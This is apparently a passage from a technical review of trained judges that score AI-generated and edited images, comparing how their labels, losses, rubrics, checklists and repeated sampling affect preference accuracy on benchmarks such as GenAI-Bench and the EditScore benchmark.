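Wu and colleagues fine-tuned all the parameters of Qwen2.5-VL-7B. Its accuracy on the editing part of GenAI-Bench rose from 40.48% to 63.97%, compared with 59.61% for GPT-5. Random guessing gets 25.9% on this version of the test, so these results cannot be compared with the GenAI-Bench figures for judges that chose between two images.

The gain depends heavily on the starting model. MiMo-VL-7B, the other main backbone (the pretrained model that developers fine-tune), rose from 57.89% to 65.72%, a gain of about 8 points instead of 23. Training narrowed the gap between the two models from 17 points to less than 2. A version built on the smaller Qwen2.5-VL-3B reached 62.79%, so the labels and the training method seem to have mattered more than the backbone's size.

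The choice of loss had a large effect on accuracy. When the group trained the judge to predict annotators' scores directly instead of learning from pairs, it reached only 49.62%. This fits the general advantage of comparisons, since an annotator's leniency cancels out if the same person scored both edits. Smaller differences between versions are harder to interpret. Adding the two means instead of averaging them lowered accuracy by four points, to 59.63%, but a sum and an average of the same two numbers always rank images identically, so the difference must come from how training went or from chance.

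The group also used EditReward to filter training data for the editing model Step1X-Edit. EditReward scored about 46,000 examples from the public dataset ShareGPT-4o-Image in 2.6 GPU hours, and the group fine-tuned the editor on the highest-scoring ones. The table shows the overall scores out of 10 that GPT-4o gave on GEdit-Bench.

| Extra training data for Step1X-Edit | English instructions | Chinese instructions |
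|---|---|---|
| None | 6.44 | 6.98 |
| All 46,000 examples | 6.78 | 6.58 |
| Top 10,000 | 6.94 | 6.99 |
| Top 20,000 | 7.09 | 7.00 |
| Top 30,000 | 6.96 | 6.89 |

With English instructions, the best 20,000 examples improved the editor about twice as much as the full set did. With Chinese instructions, the full set made the editor worse, and filtering did little more than reverse the decline. No run used 20,000 randomly chosen examples, so the table can't separate the effect of the judge's choices from the effect of training on less data. EditReward's own training data also included 606 instructions from GEdit-Bench, which may have helped it favour examples that suit this test.

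### Training EditScore on GPT-4.1's labels

For EditScore, GPT-4.1 scored each edit for semantic consistency and perceptual quality and gave reasons. Luo and colleagues then removed groups of five edits in which even the best score was low, because the task was probably beyond the editing models. They also removed groups in which all five scores were close together, because a judge could learn little from them. For example, they would remove a group with scores of 2, 3, 1, 4 and 2 out of 25 for the first reason and one with 19, 20, 20, 19 and 20 for the second, but keep one with 6, 11, 15, 19 and 22.

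The second filter can discard useful training examples because it relies on GPT-4.1's scores to decide which edits are indistinguishable. If one of five good edits slightly changes a person's face and GPT-4.1's scores don't reflect the change, the five scores will be nearly equal and the program will discard the group. A judge needs such examples to learn to detect unwanted changes.

The training itself is ordinary supervised fine-tuning. The model receives the instruction and the images and learns to reproduce GPT-4.1's text, with the reasons before the score. Its loss is

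−Σ log P(next token | images, instruction, earlier tokens),

summed over the whole answer. The reasons contain far more tokens than the score, so they make up most of this sum. The loss also takes no direct account of how far off a wrong score is, only of how probable the model considered GPT-4.1's exact answer.

This still raised the 7B model's overall accuracy on the EditScore benchmark from 43.2% to 65.9%, and the 72B model's from 62.1% to 70.3%. With one answer per image, the 72B model nearly matched its teacher, GPT-4.1, which gets 70.5%. Averaging several answers raised its accuracy further.

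### What a judge inherits from its labeller

Different people make different mistakes, and some of these cancel out over thousands of labels. A single model tends to repeat its mistakes, so a judge trained on its labels can learn to make the same ones.

A more accurate labeller doesn't necessarily produce a more accurate judge. Luo and colleagues had GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 label the same data and trained a 7B judge on each set of labels. GPT-5 was five points more accurate than GPT-4.1 on their benchmark, but the two judges scored almost the same, at 63.8% and 63.7%. The judges' accuracy was probably limited by their small size or by the amount of training data.

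The judge trained on the more widely spread scores also gave more widely spread scores. GPT-4.1's scores had a standard deviation of 3.31, compared with 2.87 for the judge trained on them. For GPT-5 and its judge, the standard deviations were 2.94 and 2.53. Preference accuracy doesn't measure this difference in spread, but the difference can matter when a judge supplies rewards for reinforcement learning.

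Huang and colleagues examined a labeller's errors more closely. Qwen3-VL-235B scored 300,000 edits from 0 to 5 on four qualities, and people scored 20,000 of the same edits. The model's labels were off by an average of 1.17 points. The group separated two causes of error with the formula

P(label m | true score y) = ρ · T(y, m) + (1 − ρ) · G(m).

Here ρ is the probability that the label is informative, T(y, m) is how often the model writes m for an edit with a true score of y when the label is informative, and G(m) is how often the model writes m when it is guessing. If the model usually writes 3 where people would give 4, a program can change the 3s to 4s, but it can't correct guesses, because they contain no information about the edit.

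The group used the human scores to estimate all three quantities, and corrected the bias. They also had the model rescore the least reliable 5% of labels for each quality after adding two human-scored examples to its prompt. They discarded edits whose labels still seemed unreliable. The table shows the accuracy of a judge trained on each version of the labels, measured on test pairs that people had scored differently.

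| Labels | Edits in the training pool | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Raw model labels | 300,000 | 71.6% |
| Bias corrected | 300,000 | 75.6% |
| Bias corrected, unreliable labels removed | 250,688 | 76.3% |
| Bias corrected, some unreliable labels rescored and kept | 274,939 | 77.2% |

With only 1,000 test pairs, the differences between the last three rows are within sampling noise, but the improvement over raw labels is substantial. Removing about 49,000 edits at least did no harm. Some of the gain may come from the 20,000 human-scored edits, which kept their human scores in the repaired sets. The experiment shows that a modest number of human labels can improve a large set of model labels. It doesn't show that the model labels are necessary, because the group didn't train a judge on the human-scored edits alone.

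### Scores and rankings in EditHF-1M

Xu, Duan and colleagues (March 2026) collected human labels on a much larger scale for *EditHF-1M*. The dataset contains 1.01 million edits of 44,300 source images, made by 23 editing models and covering 43 tasks, from changing a pose to removing noise.

Three annotators ranked all the edits of each image separately for visual quality, instruction following and consistency. When their rankings of a group of edits agreed poorly, three more annotators ranked that group. Five people also scored each of 49,400 edits on the same three qualities, which gave about 148,000 average scores. Each edit in the test set had fifteen raters.

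The dataset's 29.1 million preference pairs come from about 133,000 group rankings. Ranking 23 edits once gives 23 × 22/2 = 253 pairs. The pairs are far from independent, since anyone who ranks A above B and B above C has also ranked A above C.

To make scores from strict and generous annotators comparable, the group subtracted each annotator's average from their ratings and divided by that annotator's standard deviation. They averaged the resulting z-scores for each edit and converted the average, z, to a scale from 0 to 100 using 100(z + 3)/6. Suppose a strict annotator averages 2.5 and a generous one 3.5, both with a standard deviation of 0.5. A 3 from the strict annotator and a 4 from the generous one both give a z-score of 1, or about 67 on the new scale.

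Xu and colleagues trained one model, EditHF, on both kinds of label in three stages. It first learned to describe edits with one of five words, from "bad" to "excellent". The group then added a scoring layer and trained it to predict the human scores, with the squared error as the loss. Finally, the model learned from the pairs, beginning with edits that were far apart in the rankings, using

log(1 + exp(loser's score − winner's score)),

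which is the Bradley-Terry penalty in another form. The finished judge gives each edit three scores, and comparing two edits just means comparing their scores.

The table shows how well versions with the scoring layer judged instruction following. The correlation is between the judge's scores and people's across the whole test set.

| Training after the first stage | Preference accuracy | Rank correlation with human scores |
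|---|---|---|
| Scores only | 78.3% | 0.78 |
| Pairs only | 87.6% | 0.82 |
| Scores, then pairs | 93.0% | 0.85 |

Training on ranked pairs alone worked better than training on scores alone, even for predicting scores, perhaps because there were many more pairs. Training on both worked best, since scores make edits of different photographs comparable and ranked pairs capture small differences between edits of the same photograph.

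EditHF's accuracy is much lower on other groups' test sets. It averages 77.5% on the EditScore benchmark, compared with 75.2% for GPT-5 and 71.3% for EditReward in the same paper. Some of the 93.0% on its own dataset therefore comes from training on labels from the same annotators and images from the same editing models.

### Human or model labels, and more or cleaner data

Xu and colleagues' results also allow a rough comparison between human and model labels. EditReward, trained on human labels, scored 65.7% on GenAI-Bench and 63.6% on AURORA-Bench, another editing benchmark. A version of EditScore, trained on model labels, scored 50.2% and 42.2%. These scores favour human labels, but the judges also differ in their backbones, training edits and output. EditScore writes whole-number scores, which tie more often. Nobody in these studies trained the same judge separately on human and model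 labels for the same images, which would be the decisive test.

Human labels are also an imperfect standard. Su and colleagues cite earlier work in which annotators agreed with each other only 73% of the time.

The evidence on the number of training pairs is also indirect. EditHF's training split had about 100 times as many pairs as EditReward's training set, yet it scored only 2.2 points higher on GenAI-Bench, little more than noise on a test of about 900 pairs. Its lead on the EditScore benchmark was larger, at 6 points, but a wider range of editing models and tasks could explain that lead just as well as the number of pairs.

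*PrefGen* (2025) directly tested the effect of adding noisier data when training a judge to predict individual users' tastes. Training on the project's own curated data gave 98.7% accuracy on its test set, PrefBench, and adding Pick-a-Pic's choices lowered this to 85.3%. On Pick-a-Pic's test set, the two versions scored 53.1% and 52.1%, barely better than guessing, so the cleaner data didn't produce a judge that worked well beyond PrefBench.

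### The data behind HPSv3

For text-to-image generation, Ma and colleagues assembled 1.08 million images and 1.17 million labelled pairs. About 328,000 images came from Wu and colleagues' HPSv2 dataset, and 332,000 came from the image generator Midjourney, along with its users' choices. The group generated most of the others with models ranging from early diffusion models to FLUX.1 dev, and added 57,759 photographs as examples of high quality. To select the photographs, they retrained an aesthetic predictor on 20,000 labelled images because the public version was strongly biased toward oil paintings.

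Each pair in the HPSv2 dataset was labeled by one person. Ma and colleagues had 9 to 19 people judge each newly annotated pair. To qualify, each person had to match professional artists on at least 16 of 20 test pairs. Average agreement was 76.5%, compared with 59.9% for the older dataset. For training, Ma and colleagues kept only the new pairs whose labels had at least 95% confidence. This removes many doubtful labels, but also the close comparisons a judge has to make among several good images.

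The instructions to annotators may have contributed to HPSv3's loss of visual understanding. They tell them "do not only consider the text and image correlation" and ask for a single choice that also reflects detail, artistry and aesthetics.

### Why labels age

A judge learns only from differences between the winner and the loser in its training pairs. Take a simplified judge whose reward is

r = w₁ · (how natural the hands look) + w₂ · (how legible the text is).

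Training changes w₂ in proportion to the difference in legibility between the two images. If older generators garbled all text, that difference was always close to zero, so the judge learned a weight for hands but almost nothing about text. If a newer generator draws every hand correctly but misspells one sign in three, the judge has to compare its images by their text, which it barely learned to weigh.

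Older judges are less accurate on newer images, which seems to confirm this. The HPSv3 test set (HPDv3) includes images from newer models than the HPSv2 test set (HPDv2) does.

| Judge | HPDv2 | HPDv3 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, not trained on preferences | 65.1% | 48.6% | −16.5 |
| ImageReward | 74.0% | 58.6% | −15.4 |
| PickScore | 79.8% | 65.6% | −14.2 |
| HPSv2 | 83.3% | 65.3% | −18.0 |
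| HPSv3 | 85.4% | 76.9% | −8.5 |

But CLIP, which was trained without preference labels that could go out of date, lost as much accuracy as the others, and even HPSv3 lost 8.5 points. Much of the drop must come from the newer test being harder.

Ma and colleagues' retraining experiment is better evidence, because it keeps the model design fixed and changes only the data. On the newer test, a model with HPSv3's design scored 63.4% when trained on ImageReward's data, 64.9% on Pick-a-Pic's and 66.6% on HPSv2's, compared with 76.9% on the full mixture of 1.5 million pairs. The mixture also did best on all three older tests. However, it differs from the older datasets in more than age, since it is larger and includes pairs from the same generators and annotation process as the newer test.

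Ten months after HPSv3, *HPSv3++* (2026) introduced 212,000 new pairs made with a frontier image model. Of these, 95,000 are labelled for how well the image follows the text and 117,000 for aesthetic quality. The paper argues that one fixed scoring function can't rank images well across models of very different quality. *Personalizing Text-to-Image Generation to Individual Taste* (2026) warns that judges trained on large, uncurated datasets may steer image models back towards the artifacts of older generators.

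A public leaderboard can supply fresh labels continuously because people keep voting as new models arrive. *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards* trains its preference model on the 5 million votes that remained after the developers removed careless voters and poor prompts. These votes cover more than 100 image models and run from April 2025 to June 2026. The judge learned from all 14 months of votes in a single pass, so its training still covers the faults of models from early 2025.

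## Do reasoning and written criteria make a judge more accurate?

The simplest test compares judges that write reasons before the score with judges that write only the score. Luo and colleagues did this with three judges, and the table shows the judges' accuracy on the overall-quality pairs of the EditScore benchmark.

| Judge | Score only | Reasons, then score |
|---|---|---|
| EditScore 7B | 62.1% | 65.9% |
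| GPT-5 | 74.1% | 75.5% |
| GPT-4.1 | 69.5% | 70.5% |

All three judges were slightly more accurate when they gave reasons with their scores. Of the 1,238 pairs, EditScore got about 47 more right, GPT-5 about 17 more and GPT-4.1 about 12 more, and the last two gains could easily be chance. GPT-5 also normally reasons internally before it answers, so asking it for only a score doesn't remove its reasoning.

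Writing reasons before the score probably helps because the judge can base the score on what it has written, for example that the lettering on a sign changed. But this doesn't help when the judge fails to detect the change, as when EditScore detected no difference in the slightly smoothed portrait.

### Averaging and voting

A judge that samples its words with some randomness writes different reasons each time and may give a different score. Luo and colleagues run EditScore several times on each image and average the scores. The table shows accuracy in judging overall quality and the number of images scored per second on four H100 GPUs.

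| EditScore size | One run | Two runs | Four runs | Speed, one run | Speed, four runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | 65.9% | 71.4% | 72.7% | 37.8 | 16.2 |
| 32B | 68.0% | 71.5% | 73.3% | 9.5 | 3.8 |
| 72B | 70.3% | 75.7% | 76.3% | 3.9 | 1.6 |

Four runs take less than four times as long as one because they share the work of reading the instruction and images. On the same hardware, four runs of the 7B judge were faster and more accurate than one run of the 32B judge.

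Repetition helped much less when Hu and colleagues tried it on comparisons. They asked each judge up to nine times which of two responses was better and took the majority vote. Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy rose the most, from 71.3% to 72.5%. GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash gained about one percentage point each, and the Qwen3-VL models gained nothing. These figures are averages over all four tasks in Multimodal RewardBench 2, two of which involve more than judging single images.

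If a judge had a 70% chance of being right on every pair, and its mistakes were independent between runs, a majority of nine votes would be right about 90% of the time. The actual gain was only about one point, so the judges mostly repeated their mistakes. For example, a judge that overlooks a sixth finger in one run will probably overlook it in the next.

Averaging added almost seven points to EditScore 7B, probably in part because averages tie less often than single scores and the EditScore benchmark counts ties as errors. A comparison usually produces a winner the first time, so voting has few ties to break.

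Luo and colleagues don't report how often EditScore ties, but several of their results fit this explanation. Averaging four runs raised the 7B judge's accuracy by 13.0 points on prompt following and 12.9 on consistency, but only 6.8 on overall quality. Prompt following and consistency each depend on a single whole-number score, while overall quality combines several scores and should tie less often. Most of the gain on overall quality also came with the second run, and two runs are enough to separate many tied scores.

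The clearest case is portrait beautification, where one run of the 7B judge was right on only 28.4% of pairs and the average of four runs was right on 56.9%. If the single run picked the right edit at least as often as the wrong one, it tied on at least 43% of pairs. Breaking those ties by coin toss would have raised its accuracy to at least 50%, so at least 21.6 of the 28.5 points gained could have come from breaking ties, without better judgement. The variety of reasoning across runs may account for the rest.

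### Fixed and adaptive criteria

A judge that reasons without written criteria may focus on the lighting in one image and the spelling in the next. Written criteria make it check the same things in both, but the right criteria depend on the request. Spelling is crucial on a poster but irrelevant to a landscape without text, and a request for a dreamlike scene may not call for physical realism.

Kan and colleagues describe two successors to UnifiedReward. UnifiedReward-Think reasons explicitly before its verdict but applies the same criteria to every request. UnifiedReward-Flex adapts its assessment to the context but doesn't specify what each criterion requires or how much it counts. The group's own judge, RubricRM, writes new criteria for each request and gives them explicit weights.

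The table shows preference accuracy on text-to-image pairs. For the "verified" version of GenAI-Bench, three experts relabelled the pairs, and Kan and colleagues kept only those where all three agreed with the original label.

| Judge | GenAI-Bench | GenAI-Bench, verified | Multimodal RewardBench 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| UnifiedReward 9B | 69.2% | 72.8% | 57.9% |
| UnifiedReward-Think 9B | 72.8% | 81.7% | 65.5% |
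| UnifiedReward-Flex 8B | 73.4% | 84.2% | 69.2% |
| RubricRM 9B | 74.1% | 84.5% | 72.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 73.9% | 84.8% | 74.4% |

Accuracy improves most from UnifiedReward to UnifiedReward-Think. Both versions use Qwen3.5-9B, so the gain can't come from a newer base model, although their training may differ in more than the reasoning. The evidence for adaptive criteria is weaker. UnifiedReward-Flex leads UnifiedReward-Think by 3.7 points on Multimodal RewardBench 2 but by only 0.6 on GenAI-Bench, and the versions tested have different sizes. RubricRM leads UnifiedReward-Flex by only 2.8 points on 1,000 pairs and 0.7 on about 1,700.

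### How RubricRM judges two images

RubricRM receives the request and both images, plus the source image if the task is an edit. It first analyses what the request requires. It then chooses three to five criteria, gives them weights that add up to 100%, and scores both images from 0 to 4 on each. An image's total is

S = Σ wᵢ · sᵢ,

where wᵢ is the weight of criterion i and sᵢ the image's score on it. The image with the higher total wins.

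In one example, the prompt asks for a cranberry bog flooded for harvest, with visible red berries and geese flying in a V. RubricRM gave 30% each to prompt adherence and visual realism, and 20% each to composition and logical consistency. Image A scored 4 on everything. Image B scored 2, 1, 1 and 0, because the geese had distorted wings and formed no clear V, and the water appeared as strange horizontal stripes. The totals were 4.00 and

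0.3 × 2 + 0.3 × 1 + 0.2 × 1 + 0.2 × 0 = 1.10.

In one editing example, the user wanted a classroom poster built around a photograph of a toy airplane, with four lines of text in specified places. Two posters were compared on text accuracy and placement (weighted 40%), style (30%) and preservation of the airplane (30%). Both scored 4 for text, but one had stray labels reading "Black" pointing at the propeller and wings. That poster scored 3 for style and 2 for preservation, and lost by 3.10 to 4.00.

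These rubrics are less precise than the design suggests. The instructions require each criterion to cover exactly one aspect, but one criterion, "text accuracy and placement", covers two. The design also calls for score levels specific to each criterion, but the printed examples include none. The judge's instructions contain only a general scale from "failed" to "excellent", so a developer can see that preservation got 2 out of 4 but not exactly what would have earned a 3.

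### How RubricRM learns to write rubrics

Kan and colleagues used 31,835 text-to-image pairs and 30,695 editing pairs. Most came from existing datasets, and all the editing pairs came from EditReward's training data. The group sorted requests by type to keep rare ones in the mix, since only 6.5% of the text-to-image prompts asked for text in the image and 9.0% required logical reasoning. They also made new images for underrepresented types. Three experts scored these images out of 10, and the group excluded close calls by keeping only pairs whose scores differed by more than 5 points and on which all three experts agreed.

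The preference labels don't include rubrics, so Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote a rubric and scores for every pair. Gemini received the human label first, so that its mistakes about which image was better would not limit the training data. A program then discarded any example with missing criteria or invalid numbers, and any in which the weighted totals favoured the wrong image.

The criteria Gemini chose gave more weight to following the request than to visual quality or preserving the source image. In text-to-image rubrics, visual quality was the most common type of criterion, but its average weight was 26%, compared with 33% for matching the prompt. In editing rubrics, preservation of the source image was the most common type, but its average weight was 31%, compared with 40% for following the instruction.

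Supervised training on about half the examples taught the judge to reproduce the whole text, from the analysis of the request to the final choice. The group used the rest for reinforcement learning with GRPO, keeping Gemini's rubric fixed so that the program could compare the judge's score on each criterion with Gemini's. Reinforcement learning therefore improves how the judge applies a rubric but gives it no direct practice in writing one.

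The reward depends on the gap between the two images' scores on each criterion:

R = Σ wᵢ · bᵢ · φᵢ, where bᵢ = 1 − |judge's gap − Gemini's gap| / 8.

The 8 is the largest possible difference between two gaps, since each gap ranges from −4 to 4. The factor φ is 1.0 if the judge and Gemini favour the same image or both rate the images as tied, 0.6 if only one of them rates the images as tied, and 0.1 if they favour opposite images.

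Suppose a rubric has criteria for text, layout and colour, and a positive gap means that image A is better.

| Criterion | w | Gemini's gap | Judge's gap | b | φ | w · b · φ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text | 0.5 | 2 | 1 | 0.875 | 1.0 | 0.438 |
| Layout | 0.3 | 2 | −1 | 0.625 | 0.1 | 0.019 |
| Colour | 0.2 | 0 | 1 | 0.875 | 0.6 | 0.105 |

The reward is about 0.56 out of 1. The judge still picks the right image, A, because its total for A is higher by 0.5 × 1 − 0.3 × 1 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.4. A reward based only on the final choice would have given the judge the full reward, even though it ranked the two images the wrong way round on layout.

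The reward depends only on the gap between the judge's two scores, so when Gemini's gap is 2, scores of 2 and 0 earn as much as 4 and 2. This makes sense for a judge that compares images, but the judge doesn't learn from it how good an image is on its own.

GRPO tends to magnify trivial differences, which was a problem here because the judge wrote eight sets of scores for each pair, and in many groups the rewards were nearly identical. In a run that left these groups unchanged, the average reward eventually collapsed and the answers became much longer. The researchers then set the advantages to zero in any group whose rewards had a standard deviation below 0.05, and training remained stable.

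### Rubrics against plain labels

To measure what the rubrics contributed, Kan and colleagues trained another version of the judge on the same pairs to output only which image is preferred. The table shows each version's accuracy, in percent, on four tests.

| Training | Multimodal RewardBench 2, text-to-image | GenAI-Bench | Multimodal RewardBench 2, editing | EditScore benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
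| 4B, none | 63.3 | 61.9 | 64.7 | 72.2 |
| 4B, labels only | 65.1 | 68.7 | 69.2 | 85.4 |
| 4B, rubrics | 70.1 | 72.0 | 71.5 | 83.3 |
| 4B, rubrics and GRPO | 70.5 | 73.2 | 73.2 | 85.5 |
| 9B, none | 66.9 | 63.4 | 64.4 | 72.0 |
| 9B, labels only | 66.4 | 71.1 | 69.2 | 83.9 |
| 9B, rubrics | 70.3 | 73.0 | 73.8 | 85.1 |
| 9B, rubrics and GRPO | 72.0 | 74.1 | 75.4 | 85.6 |

Rubrics beat plain labels in seven of these eight comparisons. The exception is the 4B judge on the EditScore benchmark, where labels alone scored 2.1 points higher. Rubrics also did better at both sizes on the verified GenAI-Bench pairs and on the EditReward benchmark, a separate test set by Wu, Jiang and colleagues.

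How much rubrics matter depends on the test. Labels alone accounted for nearly all of the improvement over the untrained model on the EditScore benchmark and most of it on GenAI-Bench. On the text-to-image pairs in Multimodal RewardBench 2, labels alone helped the 4B judge only a little and the 9B judge not at all, while rubrics added 5.0 and 3.9 points over labels. These pairs are designed to be difficult for judges, so recognising the kind of image that people usually prefer may not be enough to judge them correctly.

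The label-only judge writes no reasons, so the comparison tests rubrics and reasoning together and doesn't show that the criteria, weights and scores are the useful part. RubricRM also learned from thousands of detailed observations by Gemini 3.1 Pro, a much stronger model. A fairer comparison would train a third judge on Gemini's explanations of each label in ordinary prose. If that judge did as well as RubricRM, the formal rubric would be unnecessary for accuracy, though still convenient for inspection.

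Gemini's influence may also explain why RubricRM judges edits so well. The 9B judge reached 79.7% for consistency on the EditScore benchmark, compared with 60.6% for its untrained backbone and 71.6% for Gemini. A judge trained on Gemini's rubrics can outperform Gemini because human labels, not Gemini's preferences, determined the winner in every example.

### How stable the rubrics are

A judge that writes its own criteria may use different ones in two runs on the same pair. Kan and colleagues had RubricRM write five rubrics for each request in Multimodal RewardBench 2 and measured how similar the rubrics' criteria were in meaning.

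| Rubrics compared | Text-to-image | Editing |
|---|---|---|
| Same request | 0.763 | 0.800 |
| Different requests of the same type | 0.597 | 0.651 |
| Requests of different types | 0.563 | 0.612 |

The criteria are fairly stable and adapt to the request. They adapt much more to the individual request than to its type, since rubrics for two requests of the same type are only slightly more alike than rubrics for two requests of different types. All the rubrics also have much in common, which is unsurprising because most requests call for some check of content and quality.

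The weights are less reassuring, differing by 0.102 for text-to-image and 0.110 for editing between matching criteria in rubrics for the same request. Kan and colleagues call this small, but with three or four criteria the average weight is about 0.3, so a criterion can gain or lose about a third of its weight between runs. Suppose image A leads by one point on text, image B leads by one point on style, and they tie on everything else. With weights of 0.35 for text and 0.30 for style, A wins by 0.05. With weights of 0.25 and 0.40, B wins by 0.15, even though neither image's scores have changed. The experiment measured only the rubrics, so it doesn't show how often this changes the verdict.

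### A checklist for a single image

TRM, the scoring judge built by Bai and colleagues, writes a checklist instead of a weighted rubric. For a text-to-image result, the checklist typically has 8 to 14 yes/no points about prompt alignment, aesthetics and technical quality. For an edit, the points cover instruction following, consistency and visual quality. TRM answers each point, summarises the answers under each heading, and then gives a score from 0 to 10.

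If the instruction is to remove the second cup from the left, the points might be that this cup is gone, the other three are unchanged, and the exposed tabletop looks natural. The judge must drop any point that a correct edit would violate, which should prevent it from penalising the cup's missing shadow. It must also give 0 to an image returned almost unchanged. These two rules address problems that simple measures of consistency can't handle.

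The judge doesn't use a formula to calculate the final score from the checklist answers, because it can also consider serious problems that the checklist missed. This makes a poor checklist less harmful, but it means developers can't recalculate the score from the answers, as they can with RubricRM's weights. Every point is worded so that "yes" is the good answer. Vision-language models tend to answer "yes" too readily, which may be why the judge is instructed to mark a point as failed when it is uncertain.

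TRM bases its checklist on both the request and the candidate image. The checklist can therefore cover a defect that appears in only one image, such as a distorted hand, but TRM may then judge two edits of the same photograph by different criteria. RubricRM applies one rubric to both images, so lenient criteria affect both.

A teacher model wrote checklists for about 20,000 text-to-image results and 28,000 edits, and human experts reviewed the checklists for gaps, repetition and items nobody could verify. The teacher then answered the checklist items and scored the images, and experts calibrated the results. Supervised training on this material raised Qwen3.5-9B's score for overall quality on the EditScore benchmark from 40.1% to 74.3%, and later training on preference pairs raised it to 77.3%. Supervised training also accounted for most of the gain on text-to-image pairs in Multimodal RewardBench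 2.

Bai and colleagues didn't train a version on the same scores without checklists, so it is unknown how much of this improvement comes from the checklists. The untrained model also gave both images the same score in more than half of the text-to-image pairs, so part of the improvement must come from learning to use the scale more finely. RubricRM is more accurate with the same backbone, reaching 87.7% for overall quality on the EditScore benchmark. But it sees both images together, which is usually an advantage, so the difference doesn't show whether weighted rubrics are better than checklists.

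### Adding criteria or evidence without training the judge

Developers can also give criteria to an existing model without changing its parameters. Kan and colleagues describe two such methods. AutoRubric-T2I uses preference data to learn a short list of weighted rules for all prompts, and an untuned vision-language model scores each image against them. Auto-Rubric as Reward has untuned models write and check yes/no criteria for each prompt, then make one overall choice with those criteria in view. A shared list is easier to inspect and correct by hand, while criteria written for each prompt can cover requirements that a general list would miss.

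An untrained judge's accuracy can depend heavily on its prompt. Bai and colleagues had Qwen3.5-9B compare editing pairs in Multimodal RewardBench 2, and it scored 51.4%. Kan and colleagues used a prompt that asked for step-by-step reasoning, and the same model scored 64.4% on that test. The two set-ups may have differed in other ways, but the 13-point gap is larger than the 11 points that RubricRM's training added.

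Even with written criteria, a judge may misperceive an image. In *Vision Language Models Learn to Assess Images with Specialists*, Do, Yoon and colleagues therefore add the results of image-analysis tools to the judge's prompt. One tool lists the objects it detects, one describes aesthetic qualities, one estimates how much of the image has visible artifacts, and one scores technical quality. For edits, two more tools measure how similar the faces and the whole images are before and after the edit. The judge reads these assessments, then writes an analysis and a verdict.

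The table shows accuracy on 444 pairs of edits that people made for Reddit requests, and on ImageReward's text-to-image pairs. The last column is the correlation with people's scores for single images in the AIGIQA-30K dataset.

| Judge | Reddit edits | ImageReward pairs | AIGIQA-30K |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 64.4% | 57.7% | 0.723 |
| GPT-4o with all tools | 66.7% | 58.0% | 0.805 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 78.2% | 61.8% | 0.643 |
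| Gemini 2.5 Pro with all tools | 74.6% | 60.8% | 0.658 |

The tools helped both judges score single images, especially GPT-4o. In comparisons, they made little difference to GPT-4o, which got ten more Reddit pairs right, but Gemini got 16 fewer right. Do and colleagues suggest that the tools help less with comparisons because none compares two candidate images directly. With the best combination of tools for each judge, GPT-4o scored 67.8% on the Reddit edits and Gemini scored 78.4%, both slightly better than without tools. However, these figures are optimistic because the group chose the combinations by their results on the same pairs.

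Extra information can also distract a judge. In one pair, GPT-4o failed to notice which edit had preserved the person's face and chose the wrong one. It chose correctly when given only the face-similarity tool, but returned to the wrong answer when given more tools. Letting the judges pick their own tools didn't solve the problem, since both then did worse on the Reddit edits than with no tools.

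### Do the reasons produce the verdict?

A judge's stated reason for preferring an image may be false, or it may be true but have played no part in the choice. For example, a judge that prefers an image of a dog with white ears may write that the dog in the other image has black ears. Even if that is true, the judge may have chosen the image because it was sharper. A developer who reads the reasons to find out what a reward will encourage needs reasons that are true and that affected the choice.

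The criteria in RubricRM's training data may not be the ones people used to choose the winning image. Gemini was given the winner before it chose the criteria, and the program deleted every example whose weighted totals disagreed with the label. Suppose poster A scores 4 for spelling and 2 for style, while poster B scores 2 and 4. With weights of 0.6 for spelling and 0.4 for style, A wins by 3.2 to 2.8. With the weights reversed, B wins by the same margin. The same scores can therefore support either label, so a rubric's agreement with the label is no evidence that it captures why people chose that image.

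In use, RubricRM is given both images, but no label, before it writes the rubric. It could favour one image first and then choose weights that support that preference. Writing the reasons before the verdict doesn't rule this out, because the model's internal state can already favour one image when it writes the first word. A judge that had to set its criteria and weights from the request alone, before it was given either image, couldn't adjust them to support a preference, though it could still adjust the scores.

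Kan and colleagues point out that Gemini, the teacher, only turns an existing human preference into a rubric, so its biases can affect the criteria but not which image wins. To see how much the criteria depend on the teacher, they had Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Luna write rubrics for the same 400 comparisons with the same labels. Averaged across pairs of teachers, the rubrics shared at least one criterion in 91.5% of comparisons, but the average overlap was only 0.53, and it was 0.45 for Gemini and GPT. Kan and colleagues take this as substantial agreement, since different valid criteria can support the same preference. The limited overlap also means that much of each rubric reflects the teacher's choice of explanation. Kan and colleagues warn against treating the rubrics as "guaranteed causal explanations" of a decision.

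Some evidence suggests that written reasons affect verdicts. EditScore was less accurate when it wrote only a score, and RubricRM was mostly more accurate than the version trained on labels alone. Neither result shows that the content of the reasons matters, since writing any relevant text might give a model more opportunity to process the images. A more direct test would change only the feature that the judge cites. If a judge marks an image down for black ears, a developer could turn the ears white and see whether the score rises.

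A fine-tuning experiment by Do and colleagues suggests that reasons help more when good evidence supports them. They had a larger model, InternVL3.5-14B, write explanations for known human preferences and scores, then fine-tuned InternVL3-8B on 55,000 of these explanations. One version of the fine-tuned model used only the images, while the other also used the tools' assessments, both in training and when judging.

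| InternVL3-8B | Reddit edits | ImageReward pairs | ImageReward scores | AIGIQA-30K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untuned | 49.6% | 59.2% | 0.419 | 0.724 |
| Tuned on reasons | 54.3% | 59.5% | 0.386 | 0.767 |
| Tuned on reasons, with tools | 58.6% | 60.5% | 0.467 | 0.853 |

Reasons alone modestly improved the judge on three tests but lowered its correlation with people's ImageReward scores. With the tools, the judge improved on all four. On AIGIQA-30K, a judge trained with the tools but used without them reached 0.798, so most of the benefit depended on having the tools' assessments when judging an image. The group didn't train a version on the labels without reasons, so it is uncertain how much the reasons themselves helped.

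Preference accuracy does not measure whether a judge's reasons are true of the image. The filters for RubricRM's training data check the format, the arithmetic and the winner, but not whether Gemini described the images correctly. GRPO then rewards the judge for matching Gemini's scores, including any based on a mistaken observation. TRM's checklist would be easier to test, because people could answer the same yes/no questions and count the disagreements. Bai and colleagues had experts review the training checklists, but they report only how well the final scores agree with human preferences.

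## How closely do judges agree with people?

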